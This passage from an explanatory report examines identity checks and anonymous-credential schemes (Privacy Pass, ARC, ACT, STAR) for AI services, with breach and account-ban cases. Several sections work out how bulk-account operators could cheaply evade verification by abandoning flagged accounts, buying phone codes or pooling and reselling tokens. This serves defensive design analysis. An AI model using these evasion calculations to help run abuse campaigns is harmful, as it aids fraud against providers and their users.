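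Persona sells this service and has an interest in showing how much fraud it stops. Its report covers many industries, counts repeated attempts separately and treats every selfie rejected on these grounds as fraudulent. More importantly, it includes only failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded and would leave out a stand-in with a valid passport.

Persona also mentions criminal marketplaces that in early 2025 offered a person's details, documents and video selfies together for $12. The buyer still has to get these past the verification software. If, hypothetically, one package in four worked, each successful check would cost $48 on average.

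This is close to the price of the cheapest Indonesian account, since 350 yuan is roughly $50 at seven yuan to the dollar. At that price, the imaginary campaign from earlier would pay 14 million yuan, or about $2 million, to pass the check 40,000 times, compared with $10,400 for American phone codes. Each account would have to earn $50 before its ban to break even, but it earned only $1 in the earlier example. A campaign that floods a platform with posts would probably have to give up, although someone who sells access to an expensive model might still make money. If the provider allowed only one account per person, the operator would also need tens of thousands of willing people, and nobody has shown that sellers could supply accounts on that scale.

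However, $50 is the price only if the operator cannot avoid the check. Anthropic does not ask everyone, so an operator can open accounts with phone codes and abandon those that receive a request. If a code costs c and a share q of the operator's new accounts has to show a document, each account that escapes the check costs

c / (1 − q)

If British codes cost ten cents, each account that avoids the check costs 11 cents when Anthropic checks one account in ten, and $1 when it checks nine in ten. The check would make the example campaign unprofitable only if Anthropic checked more than nine in ten accounts.

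What matters is the share of the operator's accounts that receive a request. A provider that is good at spotting suspicious accounts can make this share high while asking few other users to verify, so Anthropic does not have to check nine-tenths of its honest users. OpenAI avoids the problem with developers by requiring verification for certain models, so an abuser who needs one of those models gains nothing by abandoning accounts.

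A banned person cannot reuse their own ID if the provider has kept a record of it, but they need only one other person's ID to get back in. A price of fifty dollars for using someone else's ID may deter a few people who would have paid ten cents for a phone code, but anyone with a cooperative relative may be able to use one for free.

### What honest users risk

Stored ID photos and selfies can leak, and people can't replace their face as they can a passport. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that attackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users from a customer-service contractor, which had used them to review appeals about age. A few months earlier, Tea, an app on which women exchange warnings about men they have dated, said that intruders had accessed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that women had submitted to verify their accounts. Neither breach involved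 Persona, but the Discord case shows that a provider can expose its users' documents through an outside firm that handles appeals.

Shorter retention reduces this risk. If a firm deletes documents after seven days, a thief who breaks in finds about a week's worth, instead of the roughly one year's worth they would find if the firm kept documents for a year. Shorter retention does less to protect journalists and dissidents, because Anthropic, like any company, has to hand over identity data in response to valid legal demands.

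Users can also lose their accounts after an ID check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) relayed complaints that the Russian news outlet Meduza had collected from Russian passport holders living abroad. A subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic officially offers Claude, reported losing access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. The user said they held a valid four-year visa and had paid for the subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

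There is no independent evidence that nationality caused these suspensions, and Anthropic's published rules do not exclude Russian citizens. The suspensions may have another cause. In June, Anthropic's list of reasons for a ban after verification included opening an account from an unsupported location, which might apply to somebody who signed up in Russia and later emigrated. One user in Georgia shared a message, supposedly from Anthropic, that cited "a large number of signals" of rule-breaking and did not mention a passport. An honest user who receives an explanation this vague has already handed over a passport and does not know what to contest in an appeal.

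In August 2025, an OpenAI customer made a similar complaint on the company's forum. They wrote in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that Persona had confirmed their documents but OpenAI had refused them access without giving a reason. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's policy of not explaining individual results.

Other people never receive a decision because they have no document that the provider accepts. Both companies refuse expired documents and temporary paper IDs, which may be all that someone has after losing a wallet. OpenAI accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which should help many immigrants, but only from countries on its list. A developer who fails the check may have to go without the newest model, and someone whose Claude account Anthropic has flagged may lose their only route of appeal.

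Anthropic and OpenAI also refuse digital identity documents, including driving licences stored on a phone. This makes sense for a check based on photographs, because a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake. But some digital documents carry the issuer's signature, which software can verify without a photograph, and they can let the holder reveal only one fact, such as being over 18. People who have such a document must still photograph a physical card that shows their name and date of birth.

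## Privacy Pass: single-use anonymous tokens

A provider that has checked a phone number or a passport usually stores the result in the user's account, alongside everything she asks. The Privacy Pass protocol separates the check from her use of the service. The user passes the check once and collects a batch of access tokens. Her software later sends one token with each request instead of logging in. The provider can tell that the token is genuine and that nobody has used it before, but not who collected it.

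The protocol began as a way for websites to limit abuse from Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, without making honest users solve repeated CAPTCHAs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published the current version in three documents in June 2024.

### From check to token

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes two phases. In the issuance phase, the user's software goes to an attester, which runs whatever check the issuer requires, such as checking for a solved CAPTCHA, a valid account or proof of a genuine device. The software then creates a message by combining a random 32-byte number (a nonce) with some details of the provider's request and the issuer's key. It disguises ("blinds") the message and sends it to the issuer, which signs it without being able to read it. The software then removes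 the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original message.

In the redemption phase, the software sends the nonce and the signature to the provider. The provider checks the signature against the issuer's public key and looks up the nonce in a list of spent nonces. The nonce therefore serves as a nullifier. Pauly, Valdez and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme*, note that a provider must keep this list, and share it among all its servers, until the issuer's key expires. A billion spent nonces would take up only about 32 gigabytes.

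### Signing a message unseen

The cryptographer David Chaum invented blind signatures in the 1980s for electronic payments. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, specifies a version that uses RSA, a widely used signature system. The issuer publishes a modulus n and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. All results are remainders after division by n ("mod n"), and the issuer chooses the exponents so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number.

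To get a signature on a message m, the user picks a random blinding factor r. The exchange then has four steps:

- The user blinds the message: b = m × r^e mod n
- The issuer signs what it receives: t = b^d mod n
- The user divides out the blinding factor: s = t / r mod n
- The provider checks the signature: s^e mod n = m

The third step works because b^d equals m^d × r, so dividing by r leaves m^d, the ordinary RSA signature on m.

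For example, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the user wants a signature on 5 and picks 2 as her blinding factor. She computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer computes 7⁷ = 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns 28. She divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. Later, she presents the message 5 with the signature 14. The provider computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the message, so the signature is valid.

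The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the provider sees only 5 and 14. Suppose the two compare their records and also find a token from somebody else, with message 4 and signature 16. A user with message 4 and blinding factor 10 would have sent 4 × 10³ = 4,000, which also leaves a remainder of 7. She would have received the same 28 and unblinded it to 16. The issuer's record of 7 therefore fits both tokens equally well. With full-size numbers, too, some blinding factor connects any request to any token, so even unlimited computing power would not help the issuer match them.

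The toy version is easy to forge. Anyone can pick 2 as a signature, cube it to get 8, and present 2 as a valid signature on 8. Real tokens use a 2048-bit modulus, and the software scrambles the message before blinding it, following IETF's *RSA Blind Signatures* (2023). Because of the scrambling, a signature chosen in advance won't match any usable message.

Celi and colleagues also specify a version without RSA, in which only the holder of the issuer's private key can check a token. This version suits a company that accepts only its own tokens. With RSA, any provider that has the public key can check tokens without making an arrangement with the issuer.

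### What can still give a user away

An issuer could cheat by giving one user a public key that it gives to nobody else. Every token she spends would verify only under that key, which would identify her. An issuer could also spread a million users over a thousand keys, so that each user hides among only about a thousand people. Users' software therefore has to check that everyone gets the same key. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a check but leave open how to do it. Celi and colleagues add a smaller safeguard: a token request identifies the issuer's key only by its last byte, so it can distinguish at most 256 keys. Issuers do need to replace their keys regularly in case one leaks, and each replacement starts a new group of users to hide among.

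Even with a single key, a user can hide only among the people who hold tokens under it. Kagi, a paid search engine that has accepted Privacy Pass tokens since 2025, considered letting users send their language, region and safe-search setting with each anonymous search. It dropped the idea after estimating that, among 1,000 token users, only one would use the tenth most common language. Kagi's Chrome extension now has about 20,000 users, of whom around 20 would share that language if the proportions were the same.

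Tokens can keep a conversation separate from the user's account, but the provider still sees what she writes. Her messages reveal much more than a language setting does. They show which language she uses and may mention a town, an employer or an illness. The provider can also see which messages belong together, since the model needs the earlier ones to answer the next.

Timing can also link a token to its user. If one user collects a token and somebody spends one a second later, the issuer and the provider can guess that it was the same person, especially if few others were active. Pauly and colleagues note that this is more likely when a provider demands a token tied to that visit, because the user then has to fetch it on the spot. Tokens collected in advance are safer. Kagi also advises users to hide their network address when they spend a token, for example with Tor. To stop expiry dates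 from distinguishing users, it makes all tokens issued in a calendar month expire at the start of the month after next.

These precautions matter most when one company is the attester, the issuer and the website. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a company should not use a check that identifies the user, such as a login. Kagi plays all three roles and still requires subscribers to log in to get tokens. The blinding still works, but the protection depends on the delay and the network address.

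A separate attester, such as a bank, would be safer in this respect. But if the issuer's tokens work at only one AI provider, the bank can infer that the customer uses that provider. An issuer that serves many websites avoids this problem.

### A token is worth what its check is worth

A basic token conveys a single bit of information, whether it is valid, according to IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026). It can therefore show that a user passed a phone or identity check or made a payment, without revealing the phone number, name or card. But it cannot make any of those checks stronger. If an abuser can pass a phone check with a British verification code bought for ten cents, they can get a batch of tokens for the same ten cents. A woman who has trouble passing the check because she shares a handset with her family will still have trouble getting tokens.

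If an issuer accepts several checks, abusers will all choose the one that is easiest to pass, and the provider cannot tell which tokens came from it. Davidson and colleagues recognise this problem but still recommend a variety of checks for services open to the public, because a single check would shut out people with the wrong device or software. They also warn that when one attester fails, the provider can no longer trust any of the issuer's tokens, including those that honest users obtained through a different attester.

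Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) argues that quotas work only if they depend on something an attacker cannot cheaply copy. A genuine phone or laptop meets that condition, but Mozilla objects to device checks because they let a few dominant companies decide which hardware and software people may use. Mozilla's browser competes with theirs, so it has an interest here, but its objection would apply equally to an AI provider that accepted only certain devices.

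### What single-use tokens cannot do

Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, wants to use anonymous checks on AI agents, programs that visit websites on a person's behalf. The AI platform, as the attester, would check the user's login and let her agent draw, say, 100 tokens an hour to use on other companies' sites. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives three reasons why Privacy Pass tokens are a poor fit for this.

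One drawback of single-use tokens is the traffic they add. With 2048-bit RSA, the user sends 256 bytes for each token and receives 256 bytes back, so issuing tokens for 1,000 requests takes about 500 kilobytes, not counting the data sent when they are spent. That may matter to a company that handles web traffic on Cloudflare's scale, but for a chatbot it is about as much data as a short paragraph per question. The traffic grows if a provider uses tokens to measure usage, because one long document can take as much computing as hundreds of short questions. If the provider required one access token for every 1,000 model tokens, a request with 100,000 model tokens would need 100 access tokens, or about 50 kilobytes, which still seems manageable.

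An issuer also cannot set a separate quota for each site, because the blinding hides where a user plans to spend each token. Suppose five AI providers accept the same issuer's tokens, and each allows 100 questions per person per day. If the issuer hands out 100 tokens, the user has to divide them among the five. If it hands out 500, she can spend them all at one provider. She cannot safely spend the same token at two providers, because they could compare nonces and recognise her. IETF's *Rate-Limited Tokens* (2024) proposed a more complicated protocol to enforce per-site quotas. A provider that issues its own tokens does not have this problem, since they work nowhere else.

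The most serious limitation for AI services is that nobody can cancel one user's tokens. A provider that spots an abusive request can refuse it, but the same person can still use the rest of their batch. The issuer could withdraw its key, but that would cancel everybody's tokens. The issuer also has no reason to refuse the abuser a new batch, because nobody can tell it who made the abusive request.

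Unlinkability also makes bulk abuse cheaper. The imaginary campaign from earlier had to pass the check 40,000 times because the provider kept closing the campaign's 10,000 accounts. If the provider accepts tokens, it cannot trace misuse back to the accounts that collected them. The campaign's operator could then keep the original 10,000 accounts for all 40 days and pay $1,000 for British phone codes instead of $4,000. The provider could control these accounts only by limiting how many tokens each may collect. Anonymous credentials may allow separate quotas and bans while preserving unlinkability.

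### Hoarding and selling tokens

Nothing in a token ties it to the person who collected it. Davidson and colleagues describe a "hoarding attack", in which many users collect tokens and pass them to one person, who then far exceeds the limit for a single user. The participants might be one operator's fake accounts or real people selling tokens they do not need. Either way, the provider receives valid, unspent tokens.

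An issuer can limit how large a hoard can grow. If each account may collect B tokens per epoch and they stay valid for L epochs, an operator with A accounts can hold at most

A × B × L

tokens at once. Kagi allows 3,000 tokens per account per month "to prevent abuse", up from 2,000 at launch. Since its tokens last until the end of the following month, one account can hold at most 6,000. Somebody who wanted to run a million searches every month would need 334 paid accounts, however cleverly they shared the tokens.

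Shorter expiry shrinks the hoard but also gives honest users less time between collecting a token and spending it, which makes it easier to match the two events by time. A lower cap hurts heavy users. In *It would be nice to have individualized quotas for Privacy Pass tokens*, a post on Kagi's feedback forum, a customer complained of running out of tokens two or three times a month. The customer's browser history showed about 200 visits a day to Kagi's search pages over 18 days in November 2025, which would use up 3,000 tokens in about two weeks if each visit used one. The customer assumed that Kagi wanted to prevent resale and thought that was reasonable, but asked for a higher personal limit.

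The issuer can also compare where people collect tokens with where they spend them. If tokens collected from thousands of home connections are all spent from one data centre, somebody is probably pooling them. But an honest user who follows Kagi's advice and spends her tokens through Tor also shows up at a different address, so the provider would need to be careful about whom it blocks.

### Where people use them

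The largest uses of Privacy Pass have little to do with AI chat. Cloudflare describes how companies that run CAPTCHAs can ask for a Private Access Token before showing a puzzle. Apple's devices obtain these tokens by proving that they are genuine, so their owners can skip the puzzle. As Porcelli points out, the token shows only that the device is genuine, so a rack of real iPhones would pass as easily as a person using one. Cloudflare's *Privacy Pass* reports that the company also uses Privacy Pass to control access to its own privacy services.

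Apple has gone further than other AI services in using single-use tokens. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices, sends harder requests to a cloud system called Private Cloud Compute. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* explains that a device first proves it is authentic Apple hardware and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for batches of single-use tokens and uses one for each request. Researchers at Ohio State University showed that on macOS 26.0 an attacker could steal these tokens and use them on another device, so a valid token did not prove that a request came from the hardware Apple had checked.

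Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, uses unlinkable tokens for paying users of Leo, its AI assistant. Brave says the tokens prove that subscribers have paid without linking the purchase to their use of Leo, and that it routes requests through a server that hides their network addresses. The free version needs no account. This separation seems to inconvenience people with several devices. A reply in the Brave user forum thread *Someday* explains that each device receives its own tokens and that subscriptions do not sync between devices. Leo can also use models run by other companies. If a subscriber misused one of these models, the company running it could ban Brave but not the individual subscriber.

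Kagi accepts Privacy Pass tokens for only some of its AI features. At launch, it said its chatbot, Kagi Assistant, would accept them within weeks, but its help page still lists this as a plan. One obstacle was that only subscribers to the most expensive plan could use Assistant, and a basic token does not show which plan a user has. Kagi could have used a different key for each plan, but that would have split its users into smaller, less anonymous groups. In October 2026, it extended Privacy Pass to two smaller AI features in its search engine, Quick Answer and Inline Summarize, according to Kagi's *Changelog* (2026).

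Kagi also left out its trial accounts and its cheapest plan, both of which limit the number of searches. Users could lose their whole allowance by uninstalling the extension, and Kagi feared that some might redeem more tokens than their plan allowed. Kagi found free and limited quotas the hardest to combine with tokens, which is discouraging because abusers of AI services drain these quotas most often.

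None of this shows how much abuse such tokens allow. The Ohio State researchers showed that theft was possible but did not measure how often it happens. Kagi has a cap to limit abuse but gives no figures for attempted resale. Unlinkability makes such figures hard to collect, because a provider that receives 3,000 valid tokens cannot tell whether they came from one subscriber or 3,000.

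## Anonymous credentials with quotas and bans

With access tokens, a user who wants to ask 1,000 questions has to collect 1,000 tokens, and each one shows only that she passed some check. She can instead collect a single anonymous credential, show it many times, and use it to prove facts about herself that the issuer has signed.

Suppose the issuer signs a statement that contains a secret number and a user's nationality, date of birth and expiry date for the credential. If a service admits only adults, her software sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds such a statement, that she was born at least 18 years ago and that the statement is still valid. The service does not see her name or birthday, and it cannot tell whether two proofs come from the same credential. The facts she proves can still identify her if few people share them, such as being Maltese and born before 1940.

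According to Matthew Green's *Anonymous credentials: an illustrated primer*, this privacy also makes copied credentials harder to detect. If a service cannot tell whether two uses came from the same credential, it cannot tell that a thousand people are using one stolen credential, so it needs to limit how often each credential works.

### A count the provider cannot read

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) let a user show one credential up to N times at each site. Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026) set out the mathematics in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*. The user's software picks a random secret m and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer returns a credential that works only together with m. For each request, the software then computes a tag, which serves as the nullifier:

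tag = (m + i)⁻¹ × T

Here i is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one with each request. T is an elliptic curve point that anyone can compute from a public label, such as the site's name and the date. The −1 means the inverse of m + i modulo a very large prime p, which is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by m + i and divide by p. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover the number from the result, so the tag reveals neither m nor i.

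The software also sends a zero-knowledge proof that a genuine credential contains m, that the tag was computed from m and some counter i, and that i lies between 0 and N − 1. The provider checks the proof and refuses any tag it has seen before.

A small example shows why request N + 1 fails. Let p = 11, m = 3 and N = 3. The inverse of 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The inverse of 4 is 3, and the inverse of 5 is 9. The user's three tags, for i = 0, 1 and 2, are therefore 4T, 3T and 9T. For a fourth request, she could set i to 3, which gives the unused tag 2T, but she cannot prove that i is less than N. She could also reuse i = 0, but that repeats 4T, which is already on the provider's list. The provider would then know that two requests came from the same credential, but not whose it is.

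Another site has a different T, so she gets three fresh tags there, and the two sites cannot match them with the first three. When five AI providers accepted single-use tokens from the same issuer, the user had to divide 100 tokens among them. With these tags, each provider can allow her 100 questions a day. She can also send several requests at once, because no tag depends on the answer to an earlier request.

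Over 1,000 requests, ARC sends more data in total than RSA tokens do, although it sends less when credentials are issued. By the formulas in the draft, collecting an ARC credential takes about 0.7 kilobytes, however many showings it allows, whereas collecting 1,000 RSA tokens takes 500 kilobytes. But each ARC showing includes a proof that grows with the number of binary digits in N. When N is 1,000, it comes to about 1.6 kilobytes, several times the size of an RSA token.

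A more serious limitation is that checking an ARC credential requires the issuer's secret key. This is not a problem for an AI provider that issues its own credentials, but a bank that wanted to vouch for its customers at five AI companies would have to give all five its key, and any of them could then forge credentials. Cloudflare acknowledges that versions anyone can check are possible but less efficient. *Server-Aided Anonymous Credentials* (Chairattana-Apirom, Harding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the user fetches extra proofs from the issuer ahead of time, so that a verifier needs only the public key. The issuer does not learn who is requesting the proofs or where they will be used.

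### Why the IETF dropped ARC

The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in February 2026 and abandoned it on 22 July. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group had failed to find an attractive version whose showings would remain unlinkable under attack by a quantum computer. The drafts expired on 3 September.

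Patton (2026), in *Late binding with PQ privacy*, explained the attack to the group in May. A large quantum computer could recover the number from a tag, which ordinary computers cannot do. In the small example, it would find 4, 3 and 9. Their inverses are 3, 4 and 5, which are consecutive, so the tags must come from one credential. Real secrets are so large that two users' numbers would almost never be close together by chance. A provider could therefore store tags now and link them once such a computer exists, which Patton thought might be as early as 2029.

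The attack links showings to each other but not to a name. But if a user mentioned her employer in one conversation and an illness in another, linking the two could be enough to identify her.

RSA tokens do not have this weakness. A quantum computer could forge new tokens but could not link old ones to the signature requests that produced them, because every token fits every request equally well. Patton considers forgery the lesser danger, since early quantum attackers would have more valuable things to forge. A provider can also replace a forgeable system later, but it cannot make old records private again.

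The group had a possible repair, in which the user would commit to a secret polynomial with random coefficients and compute each tag from it. The tags would reveal nothing as long as she stayed within the limit, N. But the computation would grow in proportion to N instead of the number of binary digits in N, so a limit of 1,000 would take a great deal of computation. The limit would also cover all sites together, which removes one of the main reasons for using ARC.

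### A balance the provider cannot see

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) already pass the quantum test, according to Patton. In this design, by Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, the user holds a balance that only she can see. Every request uses up her credit token, and the provider issues a new one for what is left. Suppose she buys 1,000 credits and makes two requests:

- **Purchase.** Her software picks a random nullifier k₁ and sends it in sealed form, mixed with another random number so that the provider cannot read it. The provider signs the sealed nullifier together with the amount, 1,000.
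- **First request, at a price of 50.** She reveals k₁ and the price, and proves that she holds a signed token with this nullifier and at least 50 credits. She also sends a new nullifier k₂ and the remainder, 950, both sealed. The provider writes k₁ on its list of spent nullifiers and signs the sealed remainder.
- **Second request, at an unknown price.** She reveals k₂ and sets aside 200 credits. The answer turns out to cost 120, so the provider adds back 80 when it signs the next token. Her new balance is 950 − 200 + 80 = 830.

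The provider sees a purchase of 1,000 and two payments but cannot link them. The refund in the last step suits AI services well because the length of an answer is unknown until the model has written it.

The user must also prove that her remainder is not negative. Her software writes the remainder in binary, seals each digit separately and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. Ten digits are enough for any balance up to 1,023. If she tried to spend 1,000 from a balance of 950, the remainder of −50 could not be written this way. The proof is 32 × (14 + 4L) bytes long for L digits. Ten digits need 1,728 bytes, and 32 digits, which cover balances of over four billion, need 4,544. A provider could therefore charge for model tokens directly. A request with 100,000 model tokens would need one proof of about 4.5 kilobytes instead of the 100 access tokens in the earlier example.

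Hidden balances could also help with the free and limited plans that Kagi left out of its token system. A free trial could be a small balance signed with the same key as everyone else's. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists separate limits for different users among the reasons to prefer ACT.

This design limits a user to one request at a time, because she has to wait for a new token before she can spend again. Schlesinger sees this as an advantage because it also slows down abusers. But someone who switches between a laptop and a phone, or whose AI agent sends twenty requests at once, would need a separate credit token for each device or parallel task.

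ACT is also further from becoming a standard than ARC was. No IETF group had adopted the February 2026 version, an individual draft set to expire on 17 August. A companion draft with the same expiry date, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Meunier, 2026), describes how to carry these tokens over Privacy Pass. Schlesinger told the working group that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the technology to limit AI agents, and that Chrome and Firefox were exploring uses on the web.

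### Banning a person nobody can name

With ACT, a provider can ban a user by refusing to issue her next token. If the second request in the example had asked for help with a crime, the provider could have kept all 950 credits, leaving her nothing to spend. Banning her this way takes no extra computation and reveals nothing about who she is.

The provider has to decide on a ban before it signs the user's next token, though. A program that screens each request can do this, but a week-long investigation comes too late, because by then the user has a new token that the provider cannot recognise. The ban also applies only to the user's current credits, so she can buy another 1,000 unless the issuer limits how often each person may do so. If the provider bans an honest user by mistake, then to get her credits back she has to show that the rejected request was hers.

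Refusing to reissue could still eliminate the saving that single-use tokens gave the hypothetical bulk campaign. If the provider recognises abusive requests and cancels each balance after ten days on average, the operator's British phone codes would again cost $4,000 instead of $1,000. This works only if individual requests look abusive, because the provider cannot link harmless-looking requests to the same campaign.

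For slower investigations, the provider can use the monthly pseudonym described earlier, n = F(K, provider, epoch), although this links each user's activity within a month. The provider then has until the end of the month to notice a pattern, and it can enforce a ban with a single lookup. A ban imposed at a random time in the month lasts half a month on average.

Porcelli describes SyRA, a scheme that turns an existing identity into one pseudonym per context. The European Union's digital identity wallets must also be able to create a pseudonym for each service. But under the current plans, a user can hold several pseudonyms at the same service and delete them, so someone who loses an account can return under a new pseudonym. The wallet designers' requirements still include a version that limits users' pseudonyms, but no wallet offers it yet.

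Blocklists can keep a user banned even after her pseudonym changes. In Nymble, a system from the late 2000s, one authority sees the user's network address and gives her a pseudonym. A second authority turns the pseudonym into a series of tickets, one for each short period of time. If a site complains about a ticket, the second authority gives the site the means to recognise that user's later tickets, while her earlier ones remain anonymous. The site never learns her address. Nymble needs little computation, and the amount depends on the number of periods. However, *STAR* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2026) points out that users lose their anonymity completely if the authorities collude with the site.

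Other blocklists work without such authorities. The provider publishes a list of banned pseudonyms or tags, and each user proves in zero knowledge that her secret did not produce any of them. The simplest version needs a separate proof for every entry. If each proof took a hypothetical 0.1 milliseconds, a list of 100,000 bans would add ten seconds to every request, which is too long for a chat.

A provider could combine the last two methods. Users would keep one pseudonym for a month and prove that they are not on the list only when they switch to a new one. The proof would take ten seconds a month, which would bother hardly anyone. Bans could last for years, and the provider could never link more than a month of a user's activity. This would suit cases like the one in Tumbler Ridge, where the provider wants to keep out one particular person for good. But it works only if the issuer gives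 each person just one credential, because a banned person could otherwise return with a second credential and a new secret.

### Copies, loans and sales

A quota limits the damage from copying a credential. If ten friends share an ARC credential that allows 100 requests at a site, they get 100 requests between them. With ACT, the first person to spend a copied token makes all the other copies worthless. A credential that only proves its holder is over 18 has no such limit, so one adult could share it with any number of children.

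Quotas do not stop people from selling access they do not use, and ACT makes such sales safer for the buyer. A user can spend zero credits to get a new token with the same balance and a new nullifier. Schlesinger and Katz recommend doing this when a token is transferred to someone else, because the previous owner can then no longer spend the credits. Forbidding zero-credit spending would achieve little, since spending one credit has the same effect.

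One way to prevent copying is to tie the credential to hardware. The phone's security chip creates a key that never leaves the chip, and every showing must include a fresh signature from that key. Green notes that a thief would then have to break the chip, but that a successful break could undermine the whole system. The owner can still sell showings without breaking the chip, by having her phone produce a proof whenever a customer needs one. She has to keep the phone on and connected, which makes selling on a large scale harder. Hardware binding also excludes people whose devices lack a suitable chip.

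A paper at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy proposes making sharing risky by letting the person who receives a credential betray the person who lent it. This could deter people from selling to strangers, especially if the provider's investigators sometimes pose as buyers. It would probably do less to stop a banned man from borrowing his cousin's credential, since he has no reason to betray her. A reseller who depends on a steady supply of credentials also has little reason to betray the suppliers.

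### Trusted hardware at the provider

Akama and colleagues designed STAR, published in October 2026, to avoid computationally heavy zero-knowledge proofs. It uses a trusted execution environment on the provider's own server. This is a sealed-off part of the processor whose contents even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

When a user registers, the provider checks her identity and the enclave gives her a credential with a secret user number. For each request, she encrypts the credential and a counter so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave checks that the counter is below the limit K and computes

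h = Hash(time window, counter, user number)

The enclave passes only h to the provider, which refuses any value it has already seen in that time window. Here h serves the same purpose as the tag in ARC, but the enclave can read the counter directly, so it needs no proof about the counter's value.

Akama and colleagues compared STAR on one server with ARC and with Scrappy, another recent design for anonymous rate limits:

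| Design | Time to check a request | Requests per second per core | Data per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.07 ms | 13,900 | 192 bytes |
| ARC (limit of 100) | 2.03 ms | 493 | 1,248 bytes |
| Scrappy | 5.41 ms | 185 | 261 bytes |

This speed matters for STAR's main purpose, protecting websites against floods of connections, but much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. A provider with a billion requests a day would need about 24 processor cores to check ARC credentials and one to check STAR's, a negligible difference compared with the cost of running the models.

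In return for this speed, users have to trust the hardware. Akama and colleagues designed their system so that a provider cannot learn who a user is by watching which parts of its memory the enclave reads, and they tested their code for such leaks. But they exclude attacks on the processor itself from their threat model, even though the provider, from whom users need protection, owns the machine and can open it.

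STAR also seems to have the weakness that ended ARC. The prototype encrypts credentials with X25519, which a quantum computer could break, so a provider that stored today's messages could later read the user numbers in them. However, replacing the encryption should be easier than repairing ARC's tags.

STAR enforces a rate limit but not bans, and it relies on another party to stop people from registering twice. ACT looks like the better choice for an AI provider unless its users need to send many requests in parallel.

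### Proofs from a document the user already has

All these designs need an issuer that checks people. Governments have already checked anyone who has a passport or a national identity card, but they sign digital documents with ordinary signatures. These were not designed for anonymous use, so a service can recognise a document it has received before.

One solution is to use a different signature scheme. The best-known signature schemes for anonymous credentials rely on special elliptic curves that lack suitable standards, and Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues report that this often prevents their use in the public sector. BBS#, a candidate for the European wallet, avoids these curves by having the issuer help each time the user shows a credential, much as these researchers' own scheme does.

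Longfellow, a scheme by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat at Google, works with existing mobile identity documents. The user's phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds one with a valid government signature, that the document has not expired or been revoked, and that it belongs to this phone. The phone can reveal a single fact from the document, such as that the holder is over 18. According to Porcelli, the proof takes less than a second on a phone, and the issuing authority does not have to change anything.

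The European Commission has published specifications for both approaches. TS13 accepts any suitable proof system and defines Longfellow as the first. TS14 uses signatures designed for presenting credentials anonymously. Both leave out pseudonyms, so a provider that accepted these proofs would learn that a user is an adult but could not ban her or tell whether she already had 50 accounts.

Such proofs are therefore better suited to checking a user's status, such as age or nationality, than to preventing abuse by bulk accounts. They could replace the selfie or passport that adults are asked for when ChatGPT misclassifies them as minors, or provide the kind of nationality check that Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

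### Subscriptions and phone numbers as a starting point

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) rely on something more people have, such as an established account, a paid subscription or a phone number. The company that already knows the user vouches for her, and her browser turns that assurance into anonymous credentials for other sites. Trouton (2025) of Google presented PACT in December 2025 to the anti-fraud group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards. In April 2026 the group was still planning a working session on open questions, according to a message forwarded by Meunier (2026).

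MoLE, the protocol work behind PACT, can also start from a mobile identity document. It then produces a nullifier that stays the same for a given credential and epoch, which provides the counting that the European specifications lack. But Porcelli notes that the nullifier does not depend on the site, so two sites that received it could recognise the same user.

Porcelli also objects that a subscription or phone number costs an abuser no more than it costs an honest user. The price is no higher, but an honest user has usually already paid it for other reasons, while an abuser has to buy a new subscription or number for every identity. If a provider accepted only subscriptions that cost $10 a month (an invented price), 10,000 credentials would cost the imaginary campaign $100,000 a month. If the provider also accepted British phone numbers, the same number of credentials would cost $1,000.

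Even the higher figure may be an overestimate. An operator who buys a subscription can use it to get credentials for many sites and sell the ones they do not need, just as sellers of phone codes use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Being strict about which subscriptions are accepted would also exclude people who cannot afford one that qualifies.

### What is already in use

Credentials that people can show repeatedly are already in use. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) reports that the messaging app Signal uses them for private groups, and that Tor uses them to hand out bridges, which are unlisted entry points for people whose governments block the network. Both use the same family of credentials as ARC. In each case one organisation both issues and checks the credentials, so sharing the secret key is not a problem. The same would be true of an AI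 provider that issued credentials to its own subscribers.

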